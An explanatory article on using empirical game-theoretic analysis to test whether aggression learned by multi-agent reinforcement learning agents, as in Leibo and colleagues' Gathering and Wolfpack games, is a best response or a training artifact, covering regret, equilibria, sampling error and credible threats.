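# Testing whether learned aggression is a best response: empirical game-theoretic analysis of trained agents

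## Aggressive policies and what it means to be a best response

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, but how much it can collect also depends on what the others do. Agents trained this way sometimes learn to attack, exclude or exploit one another. Researchers can use empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) to test whether such behaviour earns an agent more reward. They play the trained agents against each other in simulation, enter the average scores in a table, and analyse the table as a game.

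Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a simple game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Either agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the shooter's only possible gain is some time alone with the apples. Some agents still learned to fire often, while those trained where apples were plentiful fired much less.

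Firing may increase the agent's reward, because the time it gains alone is worth more than the time it spends aiming. Or the agent may have picked up the habit early in training, against a partner that behaved differently, and never dropped it. A recording of the game could look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what reward the agent would have received by doing something else.

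### Policies, payoffs and regret

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as "walk to the nearest apple, and fire whenever the other agent is in line." Aggression is a policy's tendency to harm or exclude another agent, and each study has to choose how to measure it. Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired, relative to the time both agents were in play. They classed policies below one cut-off rate as cooperative, those above a higher cut-off as defecting, and those in between as neither.

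The payoff of a policy is its expected reward, given the policies of everyone else. If a policy gathers 40 apples on average beside a peaceful partner, and every apple counts equally, its payoff against that partner is 40. Often, though, later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per time step, so an apple 100 steps away was worth about 0.37 of an apple now. Because the benefit of removing a rival comes late, the same burst of firing can raise an agent's payoff if later rewards are discounted lightly but lower it if they are discounted heavily.

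A best response is a policy that earns at least as much as any other allowed policy against a given set of opponents. If attacking a peaceful partner earns 4 and leaving it alone earns 3, then attacking is the best response to that partner. Changing the opponents or the allowed alternatives can change whether a policy is a best response, so the claim that firing is a best response is incomplete unless it specifies both.

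Regret is how much a player could gain by switching to its best available policy while the others keep theirs, so a best response has zero regret. If an agent earns 0 in a shoot-out and its best alternative, holding its fire, would earn 1, its regret is 1. If u(s, o) is the payoff of policy s against opponents o, the regret of s is the largest value of u(s′, o) over all allowed policies s′, minus u(s, o).

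A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player has zero regret. If both agents fire, and neither would collect more apples by stopping while the other continued, mutual firing is a Nash equilibrium. Simulated scores are noisy and learning is imperfect, so researchers often accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

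### The full game and the empirical game

The full game is the environment with every possible policy allowed. In Gathering, that includes every rule that turns an agent's view of the grid into one of eight actions, which is too many to list. An empirical game is a payoff table for a limited set of policies, filled in by simulation. The smallest useful one for Gathering has one peaceful and one aggressive policy, with the average score for each pairing.

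Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give a worked example of an auction in which three bidders compete for three identical goods, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Each bidder's strategy is to offer a fixed fraction of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings so far, and the table covers the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of strategies.

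When all three bidders used 0.3, each earned 51.5. A bidder that switched alone to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one that switched to 0.7 earned 28.9, so no bidder had any regret and the combination is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. When all three used 0.5, each earned 36.8, but a bidder that switched alone to 0.3 earned 36.9, so that combination has a regret of 0.1 and narrowly misses being an equilibrium. Although 0.3 was the best response in both of these cases, the more forceful 0.5 was the best response to two bidders at 0.7, earning 29.9 compared with 28.0 for 0.3.

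Whether a policy is a best response also depends on which alternatives are considered. Wellman and colleagues later added a fourth fraction, 0.4, which earned about 50.5 against two bidders at 0.3, so 0.3 remained the best response among the fractions tested. The table has no entry for 0.2, and it is still unknown whether a lower bid would earn more.

Wellman and colleagues credit Armantier and colleagues, in 2000, with first describing a game restricted to a chosen set of strategies, and trace the earliest published table of this kind estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation. In 2002 Walsh and colleagues at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three hand-written strategies, and were the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation. Wellman (2006), in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, named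 the approach and presented it as a bridge between game theory and simulation. In one early application, researchers used an empirical game to help explain why the hand-written programs in a 2003 trading contest kept falling into ruinous price cutting. With Gathering, Leibo and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that had learned to be aggressive without anyone designing them to be.

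### Three games with two policies

Suppose two agents each have two policies, peace and attack. If the game is symmetric, four payoffs describe it. Each agent gets R (the reward) when both are peaceful and P (the punishment) when both attack. When only one attacks, the attacker gets T (the temptation) and the peaceful agent gets S (the sucker's payoff).

Leibo and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and the game involves greed, fear, or both. Greed means that T > R, so exploiting a peaceful partner is better than being peaceful too. Fear means that P > S, so fighting back is better than being exploited. Three standard games contain greed and fear in different combinations.

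| Game | R (peace-peace) | S (peace-attack) | T (attack-peace) | P (attack-attack) | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Attack is a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | only against peace |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | only against attack |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful partner and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to attack. In Chicken, attacking also earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful partner, but it earns 0 instead of 1 against an attacker, so an agent should attack only if its partner will not. In Stag Hunt, attacking earns 3 instead of 4 against a peaceful partner and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker, so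 an agent does better to attack only when its partner is attacking.

Greed and fear here refer strictly to differences between payoffs, as in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016), with no claim about what an agent thinks or feels. Either difference can be zero or negative. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) set out the four combinations of sign in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*. The table above omits one of these, the harmony game, which has neither greed nor fear. In that game, peace is the best response whatever the other agent does. If two trained agents fight even though their payoffs form a harmony game, each would get more reward by choosing peace, so the explanation has to lie in how they learned.

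Real partners are rarely purely peaceful or purely aggressive. Let q be the probability that the partner attacks. On average, attacking then earns (1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S) more than peace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this difference is 1 for every q, so attacking always earns more. In Chicken it is 1 − 2q, so attacking earns more only when the partner attacks less than half the time. In Stag Hunt it is 2q − 1, so attacking earns more only when the partner attacks more than half the time. Whether aggression is a best response in Chicken and Stag Hunt therefore depends on how often the partner attacks as well as on the payoffs.

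### Why training can produce the wrong policy

Reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward policies that have earned more, but it does not guarantee a best response. A training artifact is behaviour that persists because of the learning process or the training partners, although a better-paid alternative exists. Aggression can survive in this way for several reasons:

- Partners keep changing while they learn, so an agent may go on firing after the partner that made firing worthwhile has changed its ways.
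- An agent can overfit to one partner, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) observed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and its attacks may then fail against anyone who moves differently.
- With too little exploration, meaning too few trials of anything but its current favourite action, an agent may never discover what peace would have earned.
- A neural network with too little capacity may be unable to learn the better policy, if that policy is the more complicated one.

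A best response can stop being one when a partner changes its policy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the example in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), Paper is the best response to a partner that always plays Rock, but only until the partner learns something else. An agent can also choose the right action and still score badly because the other agents happened to be exploring poor actions at that moment. In Gathering, an agent that holds its fire while its partner is shooting at random would record a low score for not shooting.

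*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that agents that learn independently and simultaneously often drift into greedy behaviour and mutual defection. This is a reason to suspect that their aggression is an artifact of training, but it doesn't establish that, because perfect best responders would also end up in mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses learners whose behaviour also changes the environment they play in. When they explored little, those that began with a strong enough preference for defection never reached cooperation. Moderate exploration prevented them from getting stuck in defection, but too much could undermine cooperation again. Defection under low exploration was a stable equilibrium of the learning process, so the result does not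 show that an agent could have done better by being the only one to stop defecting.

Peacefulness can be an artifact for the same reasons. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering, which they attribute to aiming at a moving rival being harder to learn than picking up apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more when both are near the capture. Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often in this game, since coordinating is harder than hunting alone. An agent with a small network might therefore be peaceful in Gathering or uncooperative in Wolfpack because it cannot learn the harder skill. The experiment shows that network capacity affects what agents learn, but because it measured behaviour and not regret, it does not show that either policy was a mistake.

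Studies of pricing programs come closer to finding agents that stay peaceful when attacking would earn them more. In these studies, attacking means undercutting a rival seller, and staying peaceful means keeping the price high. Programs that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, often settle on prices above the competitive level. A common interpretation is that they have learned to punish undercutting, which would make keeping the price high a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, switched off the learning and tested the frozen policies. They concluded that high prices survive because the programs never try to undercut, even though undercutting would be profitable. When they paired frozen programs from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%, which suggests that each program had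 adapted to one particular partner.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a compatible result mathematically. Once the algorithms stop experimenting, their prices become fixed. The paper classes this as "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to find the profitable price cut, whereas "genuine" collusion rests on rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. A peaceful policy therefore needs to be tested as a best response, just as an aggressive one does, although these results don't prove that peaceful agents in other environments are making a mistake.

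### Best response, equilibrium and the good of the group

Aggression can be a best response without being part of an equilibrium. In the auction, 0.5 was the best reply to two bidders at 0.7. But 0.7 was never worth bidding, and once it is removed, 0.3 earns more than 0.5 against all remaining bids, so no equilibrium of that table contains a bid of 0.5. Similarly, in Chicken, two agents that train separately against peaceful partners can each correctly learn to attack. If they then meet, both earn 0 and either could earn 1 by backing down, so the pair is not an equilibrium even though each policy was a best response to its training partner.

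Whether an outcome is good for the group is a separate question. Mutual attack is an equilibrium in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and it gives the two agents a total of 2 in each game. Mutual peace would give them 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 8 in Stag Hunt. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses the term strict social dilemma for cases where agents can be at a Nash equilibrium that is collectively worse than another stable outcome within reach. Stag Hunt fits this definition because mutual peace is also an equilibrium, but the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, since each agent would gain by breaking the peace. The answer also depends on who counts as the group, since two sellers that avoid competing aggressively do well together at their customers' expense.

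These distinctions affect how the aggression could be stopped. If it is an artifact, the agent would earn more by dropping it, and better training may be enough. In Stag Hunt, neither agent gains by stopping alone, so both have to change together, but once they have, neither gains by returning to aggression. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a joint change would not last unless the payoffs also changed.

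## What a table of a few policies can prove about the whole game

The conclusion that attacking is always the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from a table of two policies, but the full game behind such a table may allow millions. An agent in Gathering could also move out of range, wait for its rival to leave, or fire only at agents that have fired first. A small table can prove that a policy is not a best response in the full game, but not that it is one.

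### Refuting and confirming

Adding a policy to a table can raise the payoff of the best alternative but never lower it. For any fixed combination of policies, regret in the table is therefore a lower bound on regret in the full game.

Suppose two agents attack each other and earn 1 each, and the table contains another policy that earns 1.5 against an attacker. Each agent's regret is at least 0.5 in both the table and the full game, because the full game also contains the better policy. Attacking is therefore not a best response to attacking, and adding more policies to the table cannot change that. If no policy in the table earns more than 1 against an attacker, regret in the table is zero, but regret in the full game could still be large, because a policy missing from the table might earn much more.

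Wellman and colleagues say that a switch "refutes" a proposed equilibrium if it gains more than a chosen tolerance. An unrefuted proposal is a "candidate", and it becomes "confirmed" once the analyst has simulated every possible switch within the table and found none that refutes it. This confirmation does not cover policies outside the table.

Checking whether one combination of policies is an equilibrium requires only a small part of the table. A symmetric two-player game with 20 policies has 210 different pairings, but testing mutual attack takes only 20 of them: attack against itself, and each of the other 19 policies against attack. The test can stop as soon as it finds a profitable switch. Finding an exact equilibrium from scratch is harder and, in the worst case, requires the whole table.

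A refutation applies to one policy against particular opponents. If an alternative policy gets more reward by firing just as often but aiming better, the original policy was a mistake, but its aggression may not have been. To show that the aggression itself reduced the agent's reward, researchers need a higher-reward alternative that is less aggressive by the study's measure.

Adding policies to the table does not always bring its equilibrium closer to an equilibrium of the full game. The lower bound holds for a fixed combination, but adding a policy can change which combination is the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies, added one at a time. With only the first, the table's equilibrium has a full-game regret of 3. Adding the second moves the equilibrium to a combination with a regret of 4, and adding the third moves it to one with a regret of 5. Regret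 falls to zero only when the fourth is added.

### Adding a third policy to the Prisoner's Dilemma

One possible policy, Guard, is peaceful toward peaceful agents and evades attackers. Evading takes time, so Guard earns less against an attacker than against a peaceful agent, but still more than an agent that stands still. Each row of the table gives one policy's payoff against each possible partner.

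| Policy | Against Peace | Against Attack | Against Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Mutual attack is the only equilibrium when the table omits Guard. Adding Guard lets an agent facing an attacker earn 1.5 instead of 1, so mutual attack has a regret of 0.5 and is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual Guard is an equilibrium because each agent earns 3, and switching would earn it 1 with Attack or the same 3 with Peace.

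No equilibrium of this table contains Attack. If one agent attacks even occasionally, Guard earns the other agent more than Peace does, so the other agent will play only Attack or Guard. Against any mixture of those two, Attack earns the first agent 1 and Guard earns it at least 1.5, so it would do better to switch to Guard.

Attack can still be a best response to a population that is not in equilibrium. When nobody attacks, Peace and Guard both earn 3, so agents have no incentive to keep playing Guard. If a share p of the population plays Peace and the rest play Guard, Attack earns 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which exceeds 3 when p is above two thirds. Attack earns 2.5 when half the population plays Peace and 3.4 when four fifths do, so an agent that learns to attack in the more peaceful population has learned a best response.

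A fourth policy could change the result again. Suppose Ambush conceals its approach, so that Guard cannot evade it, and earns 3.5 against Guard. Mutual Guard would then have a regret of 0.5, because a player could gain that much by switching to Ambush, a form of aggression. Mutual Attack would still not be an equilibrium, because Guard would still earn more than Attack against an attacker.

### Errors in the payoffs

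The payoffs so far have been exact, but in practice each one is an average over a limited number of simulated episodes. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true payoff. At an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player appears to gain by switching to another policy in the table. The estimates may understate the alternative's payoff by up to ε and overstate the current policy's payoff by up to ε, so the true gain from switching is at most 2ε. This equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium, or 2ε-equilibrium, of the true game over the same policies.

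Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this result for any number of players in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Their proof compares true and estimated payoffs for one fixed list of policies, so it does not limit the payoff an unlisted policy could get. The "true underlying game" they refer to is therefore restricted to the listed policies.

*Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) adds a guarantee in the other direction, that every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated table. Every 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated table is also a 4ε-equilibrium of the true one. To avoid missing a peaceful equilibrium, an analyst should therefore look for approximate equilibria in the estimated table as well as exact ones.

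The same reasoning applies to refutation. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, an estimated gain proves a true gain only if it is larger than 2ε. For example, Guard's true payoff against an attacker is 0.5 higher than Attack's. If every estimate is within 0.1, the estimated advantage is at least 0.3, which is more than the required 0.2. If errors can reach 0.3, the estimates could show Guard doing 0.1 worse than Attack.

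Near-ties between payoffs are especially sensitive to simulation error. In the Guard table, suppose simulation puts Peace at 3.05 against Guard and Guard at 2.98 against itself, instead of 3 for both, and gets every other payoff right. In the estimated game, mutual Guard is no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in which both agents use the same mixture is about 66% Peace, 33% Guard and 1.5% Attack. Errors of at most 0.05 have produced an equilibrium that includes aggression, although the true game's equilibria contain none. The 2ε result still holds, and the mixture's true regret is about 0.015, well under the limit of 0.1.

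### How many episodes are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. If each episode's payoff lies within a range of width c, the number of episodes m that keeps the error of one average within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

m ≥ c² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For payoffs from 0 to 4, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives 16 × 3.69 / 0.02, or about 2,950 episodes. Halving the error to 0.05 would take four times as many.

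Those 2,950 episodes give 95% confidence in a single payoff. The equilibrium guarantee requires every payoff to be accurate at once, and the chance that at least one is badly wrong rises with the number of payoffs. A standard correction divides δ by the number of payoffs. This raises the requirement to about 4,710 episodes per entry for the nine payoffs in the Guard table, and to about 7,740 for the 400 payoffs in a table of 20 policies. Most of the increase in total episodes comes from the number of entries, which grows with the square of the number of policies.

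Wellman and colleagues give the same formula with this correction. Tuyls and colleagues use a slightly different correction, and their printed formula for the sample size omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The omission affects their example from Leduc poker, a small poker game used in research, with payoffs between −13 and 13. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the printed formula gives about 793,000 samples per entry, but they report the correct figure, 886,000. Their table used 100 samples per entry, too few for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

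They also examined three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, using 63 to 133 games for each pair. One version was an equilibrium of the table. Allowing for an error of 0.15 in each win rate, they could be at least 78% confident that it was a 0.3-equilibrium, meaning that switching to one of the other two versions might still have raised a player's win rate by up to 30 percentage points.

These bounds are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible payoffs. If most episodes end with similar scores, fewer episodes are needed. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues derive bounds that use the observed variance, and they present a method that stops sampling a payoff once further precision would not affect the search for equilibria. In their experiments across many types of game, both changes reduced the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

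Even a bound that uses the variance can be far too pessimistic. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction 20 times for each combination of two bidding strategies. The bound allowed errors of about 5.6, too large to be informative, but the estimated equilibrium had a true regret of only 0.01. Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing data to see how much the result varies, gave an average regret of 0.24 and a value of 0.72 at the 95% level. It is often more informative than a worst-case bound but lacks the same guarantee.

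Running more episodes makes the payoff estimates more accurate but adds no policies to the table. According to Wellman and colleagues, there is little strong theory connecting the equilibria of a restricted table to those of the game with every strategy allowed, so confidence rests mainly on experiments. One experiment is to train a new policy to beat the table's equilibrium.

### Credible and empty threats

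Each entry in a table of whole policies is an average over complete episodes, so it leaves out the order in which the agents moved and what they had observed. This matters when agents stay peaceful because an attack would bring retaliation, since the retaliation might not be worth carrying out.

Suppose agent B is harvesting a patch of apples and agent A decides whether to enter. If A enters, B can fight or yield. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

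| | B fights if A enters | B yields if A enters |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| A enters | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B's policy is to fight any intruder and A's is to stay out, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Entering would cut A's payoff from 1 to 0, and B would gain nothing by changing its response to an entry that never happens. But if A did enter, B would earn 0 by fighting and 2 by yielding, so game theorists call B's threat to fight "non-credible".

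If B would instead earn 2.5 by fighting, the threat becomes credible, because B would do better to carry it out than to yield. In the equilibrium where A stays out, however, both agents earn the same as before and still have zero regret. Counting shots would not distinguish the two cases either, because B never fires.

In a table this small, comparing the two entries in the bottom row shows whether the threat is credible. A trained neural network's policy makes thousands of decisions, and the reaction to an intruder is a small part of it. The table may not include a second policy that differs only in that reaction, so the same comparison may not be possible.

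### Empirical games kept as trees

A game tree keeps the order of events. It branches at each decision or chance event and records what each agent knows at that point. In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2023) build empirical games as trees that include only selected events, because a tree of everything in the simulation would be too large.

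One of their examples shows why a tree can also make better use of data. The first player chooses one of ten actions, and then one of two chance events occurs. The second player observes the event but not the action, and chooses one of ten responses. A plan for the second player specifies a response to each event, so there are 100 plans and 1,000 combinations with the first player's actions. A tree of the same game has only 200 endings. Ten combinations can lead to each ending, so one simulated episode helps to estimate the payoffs of all ten. Konicki and colleagues proved that a tree is likely to give more accurate payoffs than a table built from the same data, and in their experiments, including even a little of the tree's structure greatly reduced the error.

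Trees also let us test whether threats are credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires zero regret in every self-contained part of the tree, including parts that play never reaches. In the apple patch, one such part begins when A enters. B then earns 2 by yielding and 0 by fighting, so the equilibrium in which A enters and B yields is subgame perfect, while the one that relies on B's threat to fight is not.

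Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, extend the method to neural networks. Each branch where an agent acts represents a trained network, which controls the agent until its next decision point in the tree. The network receives all the agent's observations in the simulation, including details that the tree omits. Adding every new network at every decision point would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 decision points after five rounds, so they added each one at a few points, favouring those where it raised the payoff most.

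They tested this on an abstract card game and a bargaining game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide some items, and either can walk away and take a private outside offer, so threats to leave may be credible or empty. An ordinary equilibrium-finding program did not happen to find subgame perfect equilibria in either game, and its worst regret in any subgame grew as the game trees became more complex. An analyst who wants to rule out empty threats therefore has to test for them directly.

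The 2025 experiments also used the equilibria to guide policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly adds newly trained best responses to an empirical game. In the bargaining game, with a moderate number of additions per round, training against subgame perfect equilibria reduced regret in the full game faster than training against ordinary ones. Konicki and colleagues suggest this may be because equilibria that rely on empty threats are especially easy to exploit in the full game, but they say this explanation needs further work.

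Subgame perfection is less useful when agents cannot observe each other's moves, because a subgame has to begin at a point where the agent about to act knows exactly what has happened. No subgame begins when an agent hears a shot without seeing who fired. Whether the agent should retaliate depends on its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible explanations. If retaliating earns 1 when the nearby agent is the attacker and −1 when it is not, and not retaliating earns 0, retaliation is worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability above one half to the nearby agent having fired.

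A perfect Bayesian equilibrium includes beliefs as well as strategies. At every decision point, including those that play never reaches, each agent's strategy must be the best available given its beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule at the points play reaches, and further consistency conditions restrict them elsewhere, so an agent cannot justify a threat with an arbitrary belief.

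*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding these equilibria in two-player games. The algorithm starts with every action equally likely and even beliefs at each decision point. It then calculates how much each action would gain under the current beliefs, shifts probability toward the actions with the largest accumulated gains, and updates the beliefs to match the new strategies. After many repetitions, it averages the strategies and computes the final beliefs from that average.

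They proved that the algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Games in which agents can profit from mutual peace are not zero-sum, so the evidence for them is experimental. In about 2,000 empirical games that were not zero-sum, with payoffs on the order of 10, the most a player could gain by changing its action at any one decision point averaged about 0.01. They also used the equilibria to guide PSRO. In the card game, where one player's moves stay hidden for part of each round, the results were mostly better than with ordinary equilibria. In the bargaining game, where players had often revealed the relevant information early, neither kind of equilibrium was clearly better.

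None of these experiments measured aggression, but they provide a way to check whether a peaceful or an aggressive equilibrium depends on an empty threat. The check is limited to the policies in the tree, since a threat that is the best listed reaction to an intruder may become empty when someone adds a better reaction.

### When equilibria disagree

Even a table with exact payoffs for every possible policy can have several equilibria, though they may all agree on whether agents attack. The Guard table has infinitely many, because agents can mix Guard with any share of Peace up to two thirds, but none contains Attack. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent attacks while the other is peaceful, and in the third, each attacks half the time. All three include some aggression, but the table does not determine which agent will attack. In the mixed equilibrium, attacking and peace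 both earn 2, so attacking is a best response but no better than peace.

In Stag Hunt, mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, so whether attack is a best response depends on which equilibrium the others play. Wellman and colleagues describe a score called NE-regret, which is the regret of a strategy when everyone else plays a given Nash equilibrium. Attack has an NE-regret of 1 relative to the peaceful equilibrium, where it earns 3 instead of 4, and 0 relative to the aggressive one.

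Analysts can use a rule to choose between equilibria, but different rules select different ones. Choosing the highest total payoff selects mutual peace. A ranking method called Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread mixture. In Stag Hunt, each agent attacks half the time in that equilibrium, and peace and attack earn the same payoff.

The equilibrium a study finds can also depend on where its search begins. Many programs start with some mixture of policies and repeatedly increase the share of those that earn more than average. In this Stag Hunt, starting with 60% attackers leads to universal attack, and starting with 40% leads to universal peace. Wellman and colleagues note that analysts commonly repeat the search from several starting points. A study that reports a single aggressive equilibrium has not ruled out a peaceful one.

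Whether two learning agents end up fighting or at peace can likewise depend on how they start. If both attack more than half the time early in training, each will earn more reward by attacking and may learn to attack more. If they start more peacefully, the same algorithm may lead them to peace. Neither aggressive agent would gain by stopping alone, so their aggression is not a training artifact, but chance early in training may still explain why they became aggressive. To find out, researchers need to repeat the training from many starting points and record how often each outcome occurs.

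## Payoff tables from policies trained under scarcity and plenty

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained agents in many versions of Gathering, some with scarce apples and some with plentiful ones. They then built payoff tables by playing policies trained where apples were scarcest against policies trained where they were most plentiful. The tables show whether aggressive policies earned more than peaceful ones, but the result depends on which peaceful policies the tables include.

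### Training in Gathering

Versions of the game differed in how long an apple took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of play after two hits from the beam.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, except when it acted at random to explore. The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%. With eight possible actions, an agent exploring at that final rate fires at random about once every 80 steps, whatever it has learned.

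Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment and making no attempt to predict what it would learn. Training lasted 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce or removal was long, and much less often where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

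A simplified calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, and the map also produces 0.2 per step. Two peaceful agents then get 0.1 each, while an agent on its own gets 0.2. If a removal lasts 25 steps, the shooter gains 2.5 apples, which is more than the 1 apple it loses by spending ten steps aiming. If a removal lasts only 5 steps, the shooter gains 0.5 apples and still loses 1. If the map produces 0.4 apples per step or more, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can, so removing a rival gains nothing.

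In the much larger simulated ecology of *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), one full-strength attack killed any agent within reach. Here too, halving the damage considerably reduced the number of attacks per agent, and the population grew. The experiment measured how often agents attacked, but not whether attacking benefited the attacker.

### From trained policies to payoffs

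To find out whether frequent firing paid, Leibo and colleagues built a table with two policies per player, in these steps:

1. They sorted the policies into two groups. Their formal definition uses cut-offs in the rate of fire, but in the experiment they sorted by training conditions. Policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals formed the peaceful group, and policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals formed the aggressive group.
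2. They chose one version of the game in which to score the policies.
3. For each of the two players, they drew one peaceful and one aggressive policy at random, and played the four possible pairings for one episode each.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the average rewards settled. The averages gave R (both peaceful), P (both aggressive), and T and S (the aggressor and its peaceful victim).
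5. They checked whether the four numbers made a social dilemma and, if so, which kind.

The analysis covered every tested combination of regrowth time and removal time. Some combinations did not produce a social dilemma. Most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent earns more by attacking whatever its partner does.

An agent gained by attacking a peaceful partner because this left it alone with the apples. It also gained by attacking an aggressive partner, because two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone to collect. A peaceful agent facing an attacker did worse than either of these two because it never removed its rival and so never had time alone.

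Leibo and colleagues built the same kind of table for Wolfpack, their hunting game, in which the wolves earn the larger reward only if both are within a set distance of the prey when it is captured. They trained the uncooperative policies in versions with a small bonus for joint captures and a short capture distance, and the cooperative ones in versions with a large bonus and a long distance. Some cooperative wolves found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey first and waited beside it for their partner.

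The Wolfpack tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts. Hunting alone was therefore always a best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma versions, but in the Chicken and Stag Hunt versions it depended on what the partner was doing.

### Discounting, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the rules of the games the same.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
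|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Making agents give more weight to later rewards changes the payoffs themselves, because the reward for firing comes late. Their extra aggression may therefore be a best response to a different objective. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack, since one agent could not have collected all the apples anyway.

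A larger store of experience changes what an agent learns without changing the payoffs. Each agent trained on a sample of its recent steps, and Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps, or 100 and 1,000 episodes. They suggest that more experience of the other agent helps with dodging more than with aiming, which would make attacks less successful and so less worth learning. A larger store also keeps older episodes, in which the other agent may have behaved differently, so part of the effect could come from learning against out-of-date behaviour.

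Network size likewise leaves the payoffs unchanged. It has opposite effects in the two games, probably because the harder skill to learn is aiming in Gathering but hunting together in Wolfpack. Both games often produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not reveal this difference.

### What the Gathering tables leave open

Where Gathering was a Prisoner's Dilemma, an aggressive agent would on average have lost reward by switching to one of the sampled peaceful policies. This rules out the simplest training artifact, in which an agent would do better by adopting the peaceful behaviour other agents had already learned. A policy outside both the aggressive and peaceful groups might still have earned more.

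One such policy might evade attackers, as Guard did in the earlier example. The experiment with larger stores of experience suggests that agents can learn to dodge, but the peaceful policies in the table had little reason to, because they were trained in versions of the game where agents seldom fired and so had probably met few attackers. A peaceful policy that had practiced dodging could have raised S, perhaps above P, and then attacking would no longer have been the better reply to an attacker. The table also has no row for a policy that fires only in retaliation or one that divides the map with its rival.

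The policies also differed in more than aggression. The peaceful ones had learned to collect apples where they were plentiful, but in many of the tables they played where apples were scarce. Suppose a peaceful policy trained in a plentiful version earns 20 against an attacker in a scarce one, and an aggressive policy earns 25. The aggressive policy might earn the extra 5 by firing, or by knowing how to search a nearly empty map. Training a peaceful policy in the scarce version, perhaps with its beam switched off, would help separate the two explanations. If that policy earned 28 against the same attacker, the aggressive policy would not be a best response.

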